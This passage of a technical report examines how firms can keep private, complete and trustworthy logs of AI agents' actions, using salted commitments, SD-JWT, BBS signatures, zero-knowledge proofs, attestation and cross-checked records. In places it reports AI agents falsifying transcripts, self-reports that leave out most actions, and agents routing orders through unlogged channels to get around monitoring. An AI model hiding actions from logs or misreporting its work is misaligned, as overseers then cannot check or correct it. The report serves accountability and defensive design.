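C's order book lists customers, quantities and prices. The log of C's agent may also contain the prompts that staff typed, customers' names and addresses, access credentials and the model's written reasoning. The optional fields in Sharif's format for agent logs include the estimated cost of each action, a risk score, the result of a sanctions check and an identifier for any employee who overrode the agent.

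Each of these can hurt somebody if the wrong person reads it. If A's agent wrote in its reasoning that it would pay up to 14 euros a unit, B could raise its price from 12. Anyone who read a credential that still works could act in C's name.

Many logs use Merkle trees, which let C reveal one entry without the others. But the entry for B's order also contains the price and the name of a contact at the delivery address, which have nothing to do with the quantity.

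### Revealing one field

C can hide the fields separately by hashing each one with a *salt*, a long random string that C keeps secret:

*d* = *H*(salt, field name, value)

The table again uses invented short hashes.

| Field | Value | Salt | Hash *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | B | 9e1c… | 71d0 |
| Quantity | 5,000 | 4b07… | a83e |
| Unit price | 12 euros | d25a… | 0c96 |
| Delivery contact | (a person's name) | 66f3… | f1b2 |

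When the order arrives, C signs the list of four hashes and sends it to A's auditor, who can't read the values from the hashes. If there is a dispute later, C sends the auditor the salt, name and value of the quantity field. The auditor hashes them together, gets a83e and finds it in the signed list, but learns nothing about the price. C can't pass the quantity off as 500, because it has no practical way to find a salt that makes 500 hash to a83e. Cryptographers call each hash a *commitment*, and they call revealing its inputs *opening* the commitment.

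The salt matters because most fields in an order have few possible values. If C left it out and the auditor knew that the quantity was between 1 and 10,000, the auditor could hash every number in that range and find the match, which would take a laptop well under a second. With a random 128-bit salt, the auditor would have to try about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible salts for each number.

C also needs a new salt for every field. If it used one salt for both the quantity and the price, opening the quantity would also reveal the salt for the price. A price of up to 100 euros, in whole cents, again has only 10,000 possible values, so anyone with the salt and the price's hash could find the price by trying them all.

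The first version of Sharif's format, from March 2026, bans raw inputs and outputs from the log and replaces them with unsalted SHA-256 hashes, as it does for the details of each tool call. This hides a long, unpredictable text quite well but not a standard order with one unknown number. In the draft's sample log, the hash for one of the agent's inputs starts with the same 18 characters as the SHA-256 hash of the word "test", and the hash for the agent's reasoning starts like that of the digit "1". These are presumably placeholders, but a reader could recover a real quantity by hashing guesses and comparing the results.

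### SD-JWT, a standard for salted fields

*Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) turns this method into a standard format called SD-JWT. The IETF published it on 19 November 2025 as RFC 9901, a Proposed Standard. This is the first level of the IETF's standards track, so SD-JWT has more backing than the drafts for agent logs.

The format has three roles. An *issuer* signs the list of hashes, a *holder* keeps the values and salts and decides which to reveal, and a *verifier* checks the revealed values against the signed hashes. For the order, B, as issuer, would sign the order with its fields hashed and send C, the holder, all the values and salts. C could then show its insurer the quantity under B's signature, which is much better evidence than C's own log, without revealing the price.

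The issuer decides which fields the holder can hide. The format also hides the names of those fields, and the issuer can add *decoys*, meaningless hashes that disguise how many fields there are. Fett and colleagues recommend decoys when a field's presence alone would reveal something. But decoys can also hide whether a field an auditor needs is missing. If C's rules require a manager's approval for orders above 20,000 euros, an auditor needs to know whether C recorded one. C should therefore include an approval field in every entry and enter "none" where nobody approved the order.

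Anyone who receives an SD-JWT can pass it on with fewer openings, and its signature remains valid. If C's evidence reached A's auditor through B, B could remove the quantity. An optional feature called *key binding* prevents this by having C sign a hash of the document and its chosen openings, along with the intended recipient's name and a number that shows the signature is fresh.

SD-JWT was designed mainly for identity documents, and its privacy advice doesn't always suit logs. Fett and colleagues say that verifiers should not keep these documents after checking them, because a leak is worse when a signature lets anyone confirm that the data is genuine. They allow exceptions for legal audits, and most of what an investigator keeps would fall under those exceptions.

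### BBS signatures, which two readers can't match

An SD-JWT has the same signature and hashes wherever the holder shows it. If C shows one order to its insurer and its bank, they can tell they have seen the same document, even if C revealed different fields to each. This is useful in a dispute, but it would let shops track a person whose agent shows the same signed credential at all of them. To prevent this, the issuer can supply a batch of copies with different salts and keys, one for each shop. As Fett and colleagues acknowledge, the issuer can still track the person if the shops cooperate with it, and a government issuer might compel them to.

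BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, avoid this problem. *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the issuer signs all the fields at once. The holder gives each reader a new proof that it has a valid signature covering the revealed fields, without showing the signature itself. The proofs look random, so two readers can't tell whether their proofs came from the same signature unless the revealed fields link them.

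On the elliptic curve usually chosen for BBS, a signature is 80 bytes, however many fields it covers. A proof is 272 bytes plus 32 for each hidden field, so a proof that reveals one field out of ten is 560 bytes.

A powerful enough quantum computer could forge BBS signatures, but Looker and colleagues say it still couldn't uncover the hidden fields in old proofs. This is an advantage for records that firms keep for decades. But BBS is less settled than SD-JWT. In June 2026, the IRTF, a research body that works alongside the IETF, still listed it as a draft without an RFC number.

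Unlinkable proofs can also be a drawback in an audit. If C had to prove that 1,000 payments were authorised, it could submit 1,000 proofs about the same payment, and the auditor might not notice. *BBS per Verifier Linkability* (Kalos and Bernstein, 2026) proposes an extension for readers that need to track the proofs they receive. For logs, it would be simpler to reveal the entry's unique number in each proof.

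### Proving a fact about hidden numbers

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. One drawback of encrypting a central log is that the log-keeper D can no longer compare the quantities the firms report. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this drawback.

This needs a different kind of commitment, named after the cryptographer Torben Pedersen. Let *P* and *Q* be two fixed points on an elliptic curve. Computers can easily add such points and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse the multiplication or to express *P* as a multiple of *Q*. To commit to a quantity *v*, a firm picks a random number *r* and publishes

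*V* = *vP* + *rQ*.

A sends D a commitment to the quantity in its request, *V*₁, and gives B the quantity and *r*₁. B sends D a commitment to the quantity in its order, *V*₂, and gives C the quantity and *r*₂, so that C can check it against the order. If both quantities are 500, the *P* parts cancel when D subtracts one commitment from the other:

*X* = *V*₁ − *V*₂ = (*r*₁ − *r*₂)*Q*

B now only has to prove that it knows the number *x* = *r*₁ − *r*₂ for which *X* = *xQ*:

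1. B picks a random number *k* and sends D the point *K* = *kQ*.
2. D replies with a random number *c*.
3. B sends *z* = *k* + *cx*.
4. D checks that *zQ* = *K* + *cX*.

D can't work out *x* from *z*, because *k* hides it. If B ordered 5,000, the *P* parts don't cancel, and B can pass only by guessing *c* before D sends it. D would catch the mismatch without learning either quantity. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2026) is a draft specification for proofs of this type.

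Similar methods can show that every payment was within a limit. Suppose B's agent may spend up to 6,000 euros at a time. For each payment *v*, B proves that 6,000 − *v* isn't negative. It writes this number in binary, commits to each digit, and proves that every digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the committed number. Thirteen digits are enough, since 2¹³ is 8,192. Pedersen commitments can be added together, so B can also prove that its total spending stayed within a budget. B should prove that *v* isn't negative either, because a negative payment could hide overspending in the total. Bormann (2026) proposes attaching range and equality proofs to fields that an issuer has signed with BBS in *BBS and Modular Sub-proofs with JSON Web Proofs*, an early draft that expires on 1 January 2027.

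These proofs are fairly small and quick to compute. With Bulletproofs, a method published in 2018, a proof that one hidden number lies between 0 and 2⁶⁴ takes 672 bytes. A combined proof that 1,024 payments were neither negative nor over the limit takes 1,376 bytes. The verifier also needs a 32-byte commitment for each payment. A laptop can make or check a proof for one number in milliseconds, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of payments.

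Proving more complicated statements takes far more computation. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in 2024 that their system, zkLLM, needed just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters had produced a given result. Newer systems may be faster, but a broker probably couldn't produce such a proof for every step its agent takes.

The proof about payments also covers only the payments in the log. It would still be valid if the agent had made another payment from an account that B doesn't log, or had split a 12,000-euro purchase into two payments. A's auditor would have to ask for a different proof to catch the split, such as one about the total that B paid each supplier.

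### Showing only what helps

Suppose B sent C an order for 5,000 units and corrected it to 500 two minutes later. C could reveal the quantity in the first order and leave out the correction. Everything C showed would be genuine, and every signature would be valid. This kind of omission is a bigger danger when a party discloses only part of its log, because nobody expects to see the rest.

An auditor can make C account for the gaps if C numbers its entries consecutively and a witness holds the total. If C reveals entry 41, the auditor can ask for the type and job number of entries 42 to 60, while C keeps the prices and names hidden. The auditor would then see any correction with the same job number. Birkholz and colleagues include a similar feature in SCITT, the standard for transparency logs. Issuers can attach a common subject identifier to all their statements about one item, which helps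 readers check that they have the full set. With either method, the auditor would miss a correction that C filed under another job number.

A zero-knowledge proof over a range of entries can reveal even less. C could prove that the quantities in all its orders from B that week, after corrections, add up to the total it shipped to B. If C shipped 5,000 units despite the correction to 500, it couldn't produce this proof, because its shipments would exceed the corrected total. The auditor must insist that the proof covers every entry in the range, since C could otherwise leave out the correction and make the totals match.

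The auditor can also choose a random sample of entries for C to open in full. If a fraction *p* of the entries would reveal a problem, a sample of *s* entries includes at least one of them with a probability of about

1 − (1 − *p*)ˢ.

If 1% of the entries are bad, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching at least one. But if just one entry in 10,000 is bad, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find out whether a supplier regularly misreads orders, but it is poorly suited to investigating one disputed order.

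C must commit to the log before it learns which entries are in the sample, because otherwise it could repair them first. The auditor must also treat a refusal to open a sampled entry as a failure, or C could hide a bad entry by claiming to have lost it. If C suspects that the auditor is looking for trade secrets instead of errors, the two can draw the sample using a public random number that neither controls.

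The auditor should also decide which fields it needs before seeing any, so that C doesn't set the scope of the investigation by choosing what to disclose. Fett and colleagues similarly require verifiers to check that every field they need to judge a document's validity is present.

### Keys that several bodies hold

C may be willing to let an investigator read a whole entry, but only for a good reason. It can encrypt the entry and divide the key among several bodies, so that none of them can open it alone. SCITT allows encrypted statements, so a transparency service can store the entry without being able to read it.

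Adi Shamir published a simple way to divide a key in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7 and any two of three bodies should be able to recover it. C draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, for example *y* = 7 + 5*x*, and gives each body one point on it:

| Body | Its point on the line |
|---|---|
| C's auditor | (1, 12) |
| A's auditor | (2, 17) |
| An arbitrator | (3, 22) |

Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing about the key because a line through it can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use a very large key and do the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint either. C could require three bodies instead of two by using a curve with a squared term.

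If any two of the three shares are enough to rebuild the key, C's auditor can't block access alone, and losing one share does no harm. But two bodies can also combine their shares in secret, and the scheme itself gives C no way to detect this. They can keep the key once they have rebuilt it, so C should encrypt each entry with a different key. Some methods also let the bodies decrypt an entry jointly without assembling the key. If C doesn't trust the bodies to be discreet, it can require them to register each request in a transparency log.

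The bodies also have to trust C to encrypt the real entry. C could encrypt a meaningless string, and they would find out only when they opened it. To fix this, C can commit to the contents and prove that the encrypted entry matches the commitment.

### What timing and names still reveal

Hiding an entry's contents doesn't hide that the entry exists. Records in Sharif's format hash the tool's input but still show the time, the type of action, the name of the tool and the outcome. If an agent calls a tool named "sanctions_check" and then refuses a payment, a reader can guess why without seeing the tool's input.

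The issuer's name can be just as revealing. In an example from Fett and colleagues, a vaccine certificate from a drug rehabilitation centre suggests that its holder may have an addiction. Several issuers could share one identifier, but it would then be harder for an investigator to tell which of them is accountable.

Firms can hide exact timing by rounding the times in a document or sending entries in batches, but both make it harder to establish what happened first. References from each message to the one before would preserve the order of events within a job, but they would also show a reader which messages belong together.

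### Signed permission to pay

The most prominent use of selective disclosure for agents is in payments. A shop that receives an order from an agent wants evidence that a person authorised the order, but doesn't need to know everything the person told the agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed authorisations called *mandates*. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the amount, the means of payment and the timing. According to Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards, each mandate has two stages. An *open* mandate contains the user's limits, such as a budget. Once the agent has chosen a purchase, a *closed* mandate authorises one amount for that purchase. The open stage matters most for purchases with no person present, which the FIDO Alliance lists as a main addition in version 0.2.

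According to No Hacks, a podcast site, the merchant receives the checkout mandate, and the payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the payment networks and the merchant's payment processor. This separation is sensible because a merchant who knew the customer's budget could raise the price to match it.

AP2's mandates now use SD-JWT. FARIGATE, a company whose software checks these mandates, notes that publicity for version 0.1 described a different credential format, so older accounts of AP2 may mislead. The 25 August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for online shopping by agents, also specifies an SD-JWT format for AP2 mandates.

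Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, which is designed to work with AP2, chains several SD-JWTs together to show that an agent stayed within the authority a person gave it. The FIDO Alliance describes the result as one record of the consumer's verified identity, their instructions and the resulting transaction. Each party sees only the part it needs to check the authorisation or resolve a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* adds that no participant sees the full record.

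If A's manager had signed an open mandate for 500 units and up to 6,000 euros, a payment of 60,000 euros would have exceeded it, and the payment processor could have refused the payment. C would still have shipped 5,000 units, because A's mandate covers A's payment, not the order B placed with C. A mandate also can't show that the agent chose well, since a bad purchase within the budget satisfies it.

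Verifiable Intent and AP2 are both new. Verifiable Intent is a draft at version 0.1, and the FIDO Alliance is using both schemes as the starting point for its own specifications. Much of the public information about their privacy comes from the companies promoting them. If no participant sees the full record, someone has to assemble it when there is a dispute, and a party that holds several openings could again choose which to show.

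### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. A log that nobody can alter seems to make erasure impossible, and a public blockchain may have no log-keeper who could delete anything.

The conflict is limited because the GDPR protects people, not companies. In the order, it covers the delivery contact's name but generally not the quantity. It also has exceptions, including for data that an organisation needs for a legal claim, so C wouldn't have to destroy its evidence during a dispute because the contact asked it to. But many entries will never be part of a dispute, and C can't keep every name forever in case a dispute arises.

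The tombstones in Sharif's format don't fully protect deleted records. In the March version, a tombstone keeps the deleted record's hash and any signature, and a reader can use either to test guesses about what the record said. A reader who can work out everything except the name, and knows that it belongs to one of 200 employees, needs at most 200 guesses to find it. Sharif recognises that even hashed data can be personal, and gives operators 30 days to respond to an erasure request, but a tombstone with an unsalted hash may do little to keep the deleted data private.

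Salted commitments work better. C stores the contact's name and its salt in an ordinary database and puts only the commitment in the log. To erase the name, C deletes both. The log still passes every check, and nobody can test a guess without the salt. With a Pedersen commitment, even unlimited computing power wouldn't reveal the name, because once the random number is gone, every possible value fits the commitment equally well.

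C could instead put the encrypted name in the log and destroy the key. This is easier to add to an existing system but protects the name less well, because anyone who had copied the key, or who broke the encryption years later, could still read the name in the log.

The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains for comment in April 2025. The Board advises organisations not to store personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles, and says technical impossibility doesn't excuse ignoring people's rights. Encrypted or hashed personal data generally still counts as personal data. The Board prefers that organisations keep the data elsewhere and put at most something like a commitment on the blockchain, so that deleting the outside data leaves nothing that identifies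 anyone. C's database follows this pattern.

A witness that holds only a summary hash of C's log is probably in a better position under data protection law than C. In European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data with the names replaced by codes isn't necessarily personal for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people in it. C can't rely on this ruling because it has the names.

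Destroying a salt erases only C's own copy of the name. If C has already opened the field for its insurer, the insurer has both the name and the salt, and C's backups may have them too. The time of the order and the name of the customer also stay in the log, and these may be enough to identify the person if the customer has only one employee.

A party can also use erasure to destroy evidence. If B used one salt for its whole order to C, it could cite a privacy request, destroy the salt and leave nobody able to prove from B's log that the order was for 5,000. If each field has its own salt, B can erase the contact's name without affecting the quantity, so the privacy request gives it no reason to destroy the quantity's salt.

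## How can anyone know that a log is complete and true?

Suppose A's agent sends B a signed request for 500 units. The agent then tells B's agent that it needs 5,000, using a chat tool that neither firm records. B's agent passes the change on to C's agent through the same tool, and C ships 5,000 units. All three signed logs contain an order for 500 and pass every check. When the invoice arrives, A denies having asked for more than 500, and nobody can prove that it did.

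These logs are missing an entry. A log can also be complete but false. For example, C's agent might misread the warehouse system and record a shipment of 500 units when 5,000 went out.

Protecting entries from later changes doesn't ensure that the log is complete or that the entries were true when written. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their recorder against tampering with existing entries and against conflicting versions of the log, but not against actions that nobody had logged. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proves strong guarantees about agents' actions, but assumes, among other things, that the record is complete and the recorder is honest. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), both parties sign each record, but the design assumes that the organisation storing the records won't leave any out.

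### Why a valid log can't prove that nothing is missing

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares two possible histories to prove that an auditor can't tell from a log alone whether it is complete. Suppose an organisation, B, claims that a manager approved every order its agent placed in March. In the first history, the agent placed two orders, both with approval. In the second, it also placed a third without approval, which B left out of its log. B's log is identical in both histories, including the hashes and signatures, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both. Calling the claim true would be wrong in the second history, and calling it false would be wrong in the first, so the auditor can only answer that the log is not enough to decide whether the claim is true.

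Disproving such a claim takes much less evidence. In a teaching example invented by Zhao, a firm claims that a person approves every email with an attachment that its agent sends to outsiders. The firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded one such email from the agent, but the complete log of approvals has no entry for it. That email disproves the claim even if other records are missing.

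The auditor would need evidence about every email to support the claim. The gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three and still passes all its checks. Zhao leaves open whether the agent sent the fourth email, because a person might have sent it from the same account. Even so, the auditor would not have known about that email without the gateway's record.

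### Five places to record an action

How much a log contains depends largely on where the recording takes place.

| Recording point | What it sees | What it misses | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its actions and reasons, as it describes them | Anything it forgets, misunderstands or hides | The operator, unless the agent is acting against its instructions |
| The host software that runs the agent | Messages to and from the model, and calls to tools | Actions that bypass it, and anything its own code fails to save | The operator |
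| A gateway that requests must pass through | Each request and its contents, if it can decrypt them | Other routes, and what happens after the request leaves | Whoever runs the gateway, often the operator |
| The service that carries out the action | The request it received and what it did in response | The agent's reasons, and requests to other services | The service's owner, such as C |
| A third-party recorder | Whatever passes through it or the parties report to it | Everything else | An outside body |

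An agent's own account is usually the least complete record of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared coding agents' reports on their work with the logs of the same 5,115 sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions in the log. Much of the gap is ordinary summarising, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. But a firm that keeps only its agents' reports has no record of most of what they did. Agents may also lie, as some did in July 2026 when they falsified transcripts.

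Host software can record more, because it carries out the agent's calls to tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 software frameworks for agents and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the host software. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its saved records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model sent several calls in one reply, the software rejected the reply and asked for a single call, but it recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. The saved records contained nothing false and showed no visible gap. Because the rejected calls never ran, their absence would matter little in a dispute about delivered goods, but it would matter to anyone investigating what an agent had tried to do.

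A gateway can record a request before it takes effect. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes AgentBound, which sends every consequential action through an outside checkpoint and has both the agent and the checkpoint sign a receipt. Nian and colleagues' firewall, Aegis, is similar. It works with 14 agent frameworks, blocked all 48 attacks in a test, and records the full contents of each tool call, which for an order would include the quantity.

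The chat tool in the example would bypass any gateway that A and B had placed only on their ordering systems. To prevent this, an operator has to block the other routes. Dai and colleagues confined agents to a network whose only exit was their recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. This is practical for a coding agent on a test machine, but a buying agent needs to reach suppliers, websites and email, and each of these connections could bypass the log.

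Kühlewind and Birkholz want the service that carries out an action to record the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reports having sent. C is best placed to know what it received and shipped, but it is also a party to the dispute, so its record needs checking as much as B's.

Bringing in a third party changes who controls the record, but it doesn't by itself let the recorder see more. If requests pass through the third party, it sees what a gateway would see. If A, B and C only send it reports, it knows only what they choose to report.

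### Comparing a log with a second record

Dai and colleagues tested how much a second record helps. They altered the host software of a coding agent so that it wrote a false log while it ran, leaving out the model's reply in 14 runs and adding an invented sentence in another 14. The log's hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. They also kept a separate record, outside the host software's control, of its messages to and from the model, the programs it started and the files it changed. Comparing the two records exposed all 28 false logs, because omissions appeared only in the outside record and inventions only in the log.

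In a harder test, the researchers fixed the rules of comparison before the runs, then made one alteration in each of 66 logs. The comparison found 64 of the alterations and didn't report an invented or changed entry in any of 84 unaltered logs. Careful reading worked much less well on an earlier set of 115 altered logs. Panels of three people, deciding by majority, found 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered logs. One language model found 49% and wrongly flagged 5%.

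These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The method also assumes that whoever keeps the outside record is honest. Dai and colleagues partly checked this assumption by retrieving the model supplier's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched their record. In a dispute between firms, the supplier's copies could be useful evidence because B can't change them.

A second record can also repeat a false entry. In another experiment, the host software changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it, so the outside record of the model's messages contained the same false result. But the researchers had also recorded the exit code, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded. In all 11 runs where a test had failed, the exit codes revealed the change. A second record can catch a false entry only if it takes its information from a point before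 the falsification.

Software can also write false log entries without anyone intending it. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a log that showed 48 completed runs within a minute when none had taken place. That log recorded the runs the test program had requested. A second log recorded what happened.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) suggests comparing the log with changes in the things an agent can act on. Let *D* be the changes between the start and end of a run, and *S* the changes that the log lists as successfully carried out. The log passes only if

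*D* = *S*,

counting repeated changes separately. A change that appears only in *D* was never logged, and one that appears only in *S* never happened. For C, *D* could come from a stock count. The paper compares only the type of each change and what it affected, so C would have to add quantities. If stock had fallen by 5,000 and the log had a shipment of 500, C would know that something was missing or false, though not who had asked for the extra units.

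The comparison also misses actions that leave no lasting change, such as reading a confidential file or moving money and then moving it back. If the same host software measures *D* and writes *S*, a dishonest operator could falsify both.

### Both ends of a message

When firms A and B both log the same messages, each log can be checked against the other. If each firm's software accidentally misses 5% of messages, independently of the other's, only about 1 message in 400 will be missing from both logs. Lying deliberately is also harder, because the other firm usually has an interest in exposing the lie.

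Two logs can even give an estimate of how many messages both firms missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If A logged *a* messages, B logged *b*, and *m* messages are in both logs, the estimated total is

*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*.

For example, if A logged 900 messages and B logged 800, with 720 in both, the estimated total is 1,000. Together the logs contain 980 different messages, so about 20 are probably missing from both.

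The estimate depends on the two firms' omissions being independent. If A and B both record every formal order and neither records chat messages, their logs match perfectly and the formula gives zero missing messages. Two firms using the same faulty logging software would have a similar problem, because they would tend to miss the same messages.

Comparing the logs can't detect fraud if the two firms collude. B and C could sign matching records of an order for 5,000 units that never existed, then use them to get a loan against C's invoice. Every signature would be valid, and neither log would have a gap. More cryptography between B and C wouldn't help the lender, because the two firms hold all the keys. The lender needs evidence from someone else, such as the carrier that supposedly moved the goods, because B and C would then have to bring the carrier into the fraud. Bank records help less,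 because C could return B's payment through another account.

Kühlewind and Birkholz also warn of collusion when the same software runs an agent and records its actions. They suggest either using an independent recorder or registering the records in a transparency log. Registration stops the operator from changing a record later, but the record may already be false when it is registered. An independent recorder is therefore the better protection against false entries.

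### What attestation proves

Attestation gives outsiders signed evidence of what software was running when it made a record. Suppose B runs its logging program in a protected area of a processor that supports this, and A wants to check it. The usual procedure is:

1. The processor holds a secret key, which its manufacturer has certified as belonging to a genuine chip.
2. When B starts the logging program, the processor hashes its code. This hash is called the *measurement*.
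3. The program creates a key pair for signing log entries and keeps the private key inside the protected area.
4. A sends a new random number.
5. The processor signs the measurement, A's random number and a hash of the program's public key.
6. A, or a verification service that A trusts, checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the measurement against the hash of the program it expects.

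A now knows that a genuine processor is running the expected program, and that this program holds the key for signing entries. A also knows from the random number that B isn't replaying an old answer. An employee of B who later wants to replace an entry can't sign the new version without getting the program to do it.

But the measurement covers the program's code, not the data it later receives, such as the quantity in an order. If B's ordering system sends C an order for 5,000 but reports 500 to the logging program, the program will record and sign 500. A would see a correct measurement and a valid signature on a false entry. Otsuka and colleagues describe a related limit of attested identities for running software, which authenticate "the container and not the content". A matching measurement also doesn't show that the program is well written, so a logging program with SWE-agent's fault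 would pass attestation and still lose calls.

Attestation helps more with completeness if B can't act without the attested program. The program could hold the only key for signing orders and log each order before signing it. If C accepts only orders with that signature, B can't place a valid order without creating an entry. B could still replace the log with an older copy, so the program should regularly send its entry count and latest hash to a witness.

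Attestation is reliable only if B cannot extract the processor's secrets, even though B may own the machine. In October 2025, academic researchers announced an attack called TEE.fail, which extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Someone with such a key could sign a measurement of software that never ran. A should therefore trust attestation more if an independent cloud provider, rather than B, physically controls the machine.

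A newer specification, TRACE, combines attestation with the SCITT standard for transparency logs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*. OPAQUE, which sells protected-computing technology, developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain that the two methods go together because attestation addresses whether a record is authentic, while a transparency log addresses whether it existed as claimed. Neither method addresses whether the program received true information.

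### AEGIS, a proposal for third-party recording

In 2026, Li proposed AEGIS (Agent Execution Governance and Integrity Protocol), under which a third party would record agents' actions across organisations. It is a different system from the Aegis firewall. Li argues that existing methods either rely on agents to record their own actions or leave the evidence in separate platform logs that nobody can link cryptographically. AEGIS specifies an event format, a hash chain to store the events and a way for outsiders to verify the chain.

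Li drew seven requirements from regulations and security research, then checked 25 existing systems, 20 from academia and five from industry, against them. None met all six requirements that Li treats as core. Li found the same gap in an earlier version of the paper, which covered 21 papers and projects.

The ratings behind this result were not very consistent. On a sample of 42, the raters' weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. About 93% of the paired ratings were at most one step apart, but a system's exact score depended a good deal on who rated it. The general finding is still plausible, because a system fails if it misses a single requirement. The finding is weaker evidence that AEGIS is the right answer, since Li chose the requirements and designed AEGIS to meet them.

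Li also published working software with 202 tests, including tests of conformance to the protocol and detection of tampering. The tests are a reasonable check that the software follows its specification, but they don't measure how many actions a recorder would miss in use between real firms. One group covers "data non-contact", which suggests that the recorder avoids handling the underlying data. That would help keep B's prices private, but a recorder that never sees an order's contents has to rely on somebody else's description of them, and it would never receive the request for 5,000 in the chat tool.

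### Entries lost under load

An honest operator can also lose entries because its system is busy. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built a control layer that checks agents' actions and appends each decision and result to a file. When the test cases ran one at a time, the log was complete. Jing then had several processes write to the file at once:

| Processes writing at once | Records lost |
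|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% |
| 4 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 31.32% |

The tests also produced 12 damaged lines, which the log reader skipped without warning. Jing solved the problem by letting only one process write at a time and making sure each record had reached the disk. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight processes, the new version lost nothing, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The experiment used one program on one Windows computer, so other systems will have different loss rates. An established database should already prevent this fault. But almost a third of the records disappeared without anyone trying to hide them, and the fault would not have appeared in a test with a single agent. Buyers of logging software should therefore ask for results from tests with as many agents writing at once as they expect to run.

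### What outsiders can do about missing entries

The individual IETF draft *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (April 2026, expires 15 October) says that evidence of agents' actions should make omissions detectable without the operator's cooperation. A and C can partly achieve this through their terms for dealing with B.

They can require B to number its messages. If C receives orders 6 and 8, it knows to ask for order 7. B should keep a separate series for each trading partner, so that C can't count the orders B places with others. Numbering doesn't reveal a message that B never numbered, such as one in the chat tool, or a missing final message, because there is no later number to show a gap.

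Regular signed entries can reveal that the last message is missing. Every hour, B could sign a statement of how many orders it had sent C, even if it had sent none. If the statement doesn't arrive, C knows that something is wrong. If B signs "no orders" for an hour in which it sent one, C can produce the signed order to prove the statement false. But the statement can't reveal an action that left no evidence outside B. And if B's software fails to record an order, B will sign "no orders" without knowing that this is false.

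An investigator can also compare B's log with those of its trading partners. This reveals orders that only B left out, but not orders that both sides left out or agreed to falsify. The investigator also has to know whom to ask. If B has hidden its dealings with another supplier, E, nobody will request E's log. B's bank statements might reveal E, if B paid from an account that the investigator knows about.

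Finally, C can refuse to act on anything that isn't in the log. Its warehouse software could require a receipt for a logged order and ship only the quantity stated in that order. If C's agent agreed to 5,000 units in the chat tool but the logged order was for 500, the warehouse would send 500. Browsers apply similar pressure by rejecting certificates without log receipts. Unlike the other measures, refusal can prevent the harm, so it is probably the most useful for valuable orders.

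The rule works only if C applies it even when breaking it would bring in a larger sale. C's agent should therefore be unable to override the warehouse software. C also needs a procedure for when the log is offline, which could be used to bypass the log unless C records each exception and has somebody review it.

Refusal can't stop actions that need nobody's acceptance, such as B's agent telling a competitor the highest price A will pay. It also doesn't capture the reasons behind a logged order. If A's agent used the chat tool to persuade B's agent to place a formal order for 5,000, the order would be in the log with the right quantity and C would be right to ship it, but A and B would have no record of the conversation that led to it.

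## Who can demand the records, and who answers for what they show?

Suppose the three firms' logs are complete and accurate, and together they prove that B's agent changed A's order from 500 units to 5,000. A can use this evidence only if it can obtain the other two firms' logs and present the evidence to someone with the power to act on it. A can try to get the records by contract, through a court, with a regulator's help, or by persuading the firms to let in an outside investigator.

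### Ways to get a record

A contract is usually the cheapest way to get access to the records. It can require B to keep all entries about A's orders for three years and to let A's auditor read them. An arbitration clause makes these terms easier to enforce abroad, because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which obliges their courts to enforce most arbitration awards. But the contract binds only B, so to reach C's log, A has to make B obtain the same promise from its suppliers before B places an order.

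A court can order a firm to disclose records it never agreed to share. In US federal courts, a party to a lawsuit has to produce relevant documents in its possession, custody or control, even if it keeps them abroad. The Supreme Court held in *Aérospatiale* (1987) that judges may order this from foreign companies too, once the court has authority over them. If C is abroad and not a party to the lawsuit, A usually has to ask C's courts for help. It can send a letter of request under the Hague Evidence Convention if both countries belong to it, but many members restrict requests for documents before trial. Courts in much of continental Europe also expect A to specify the document it wants. A trace identifier or a hash would let A ask for a particular entry instead of everything C has about B.

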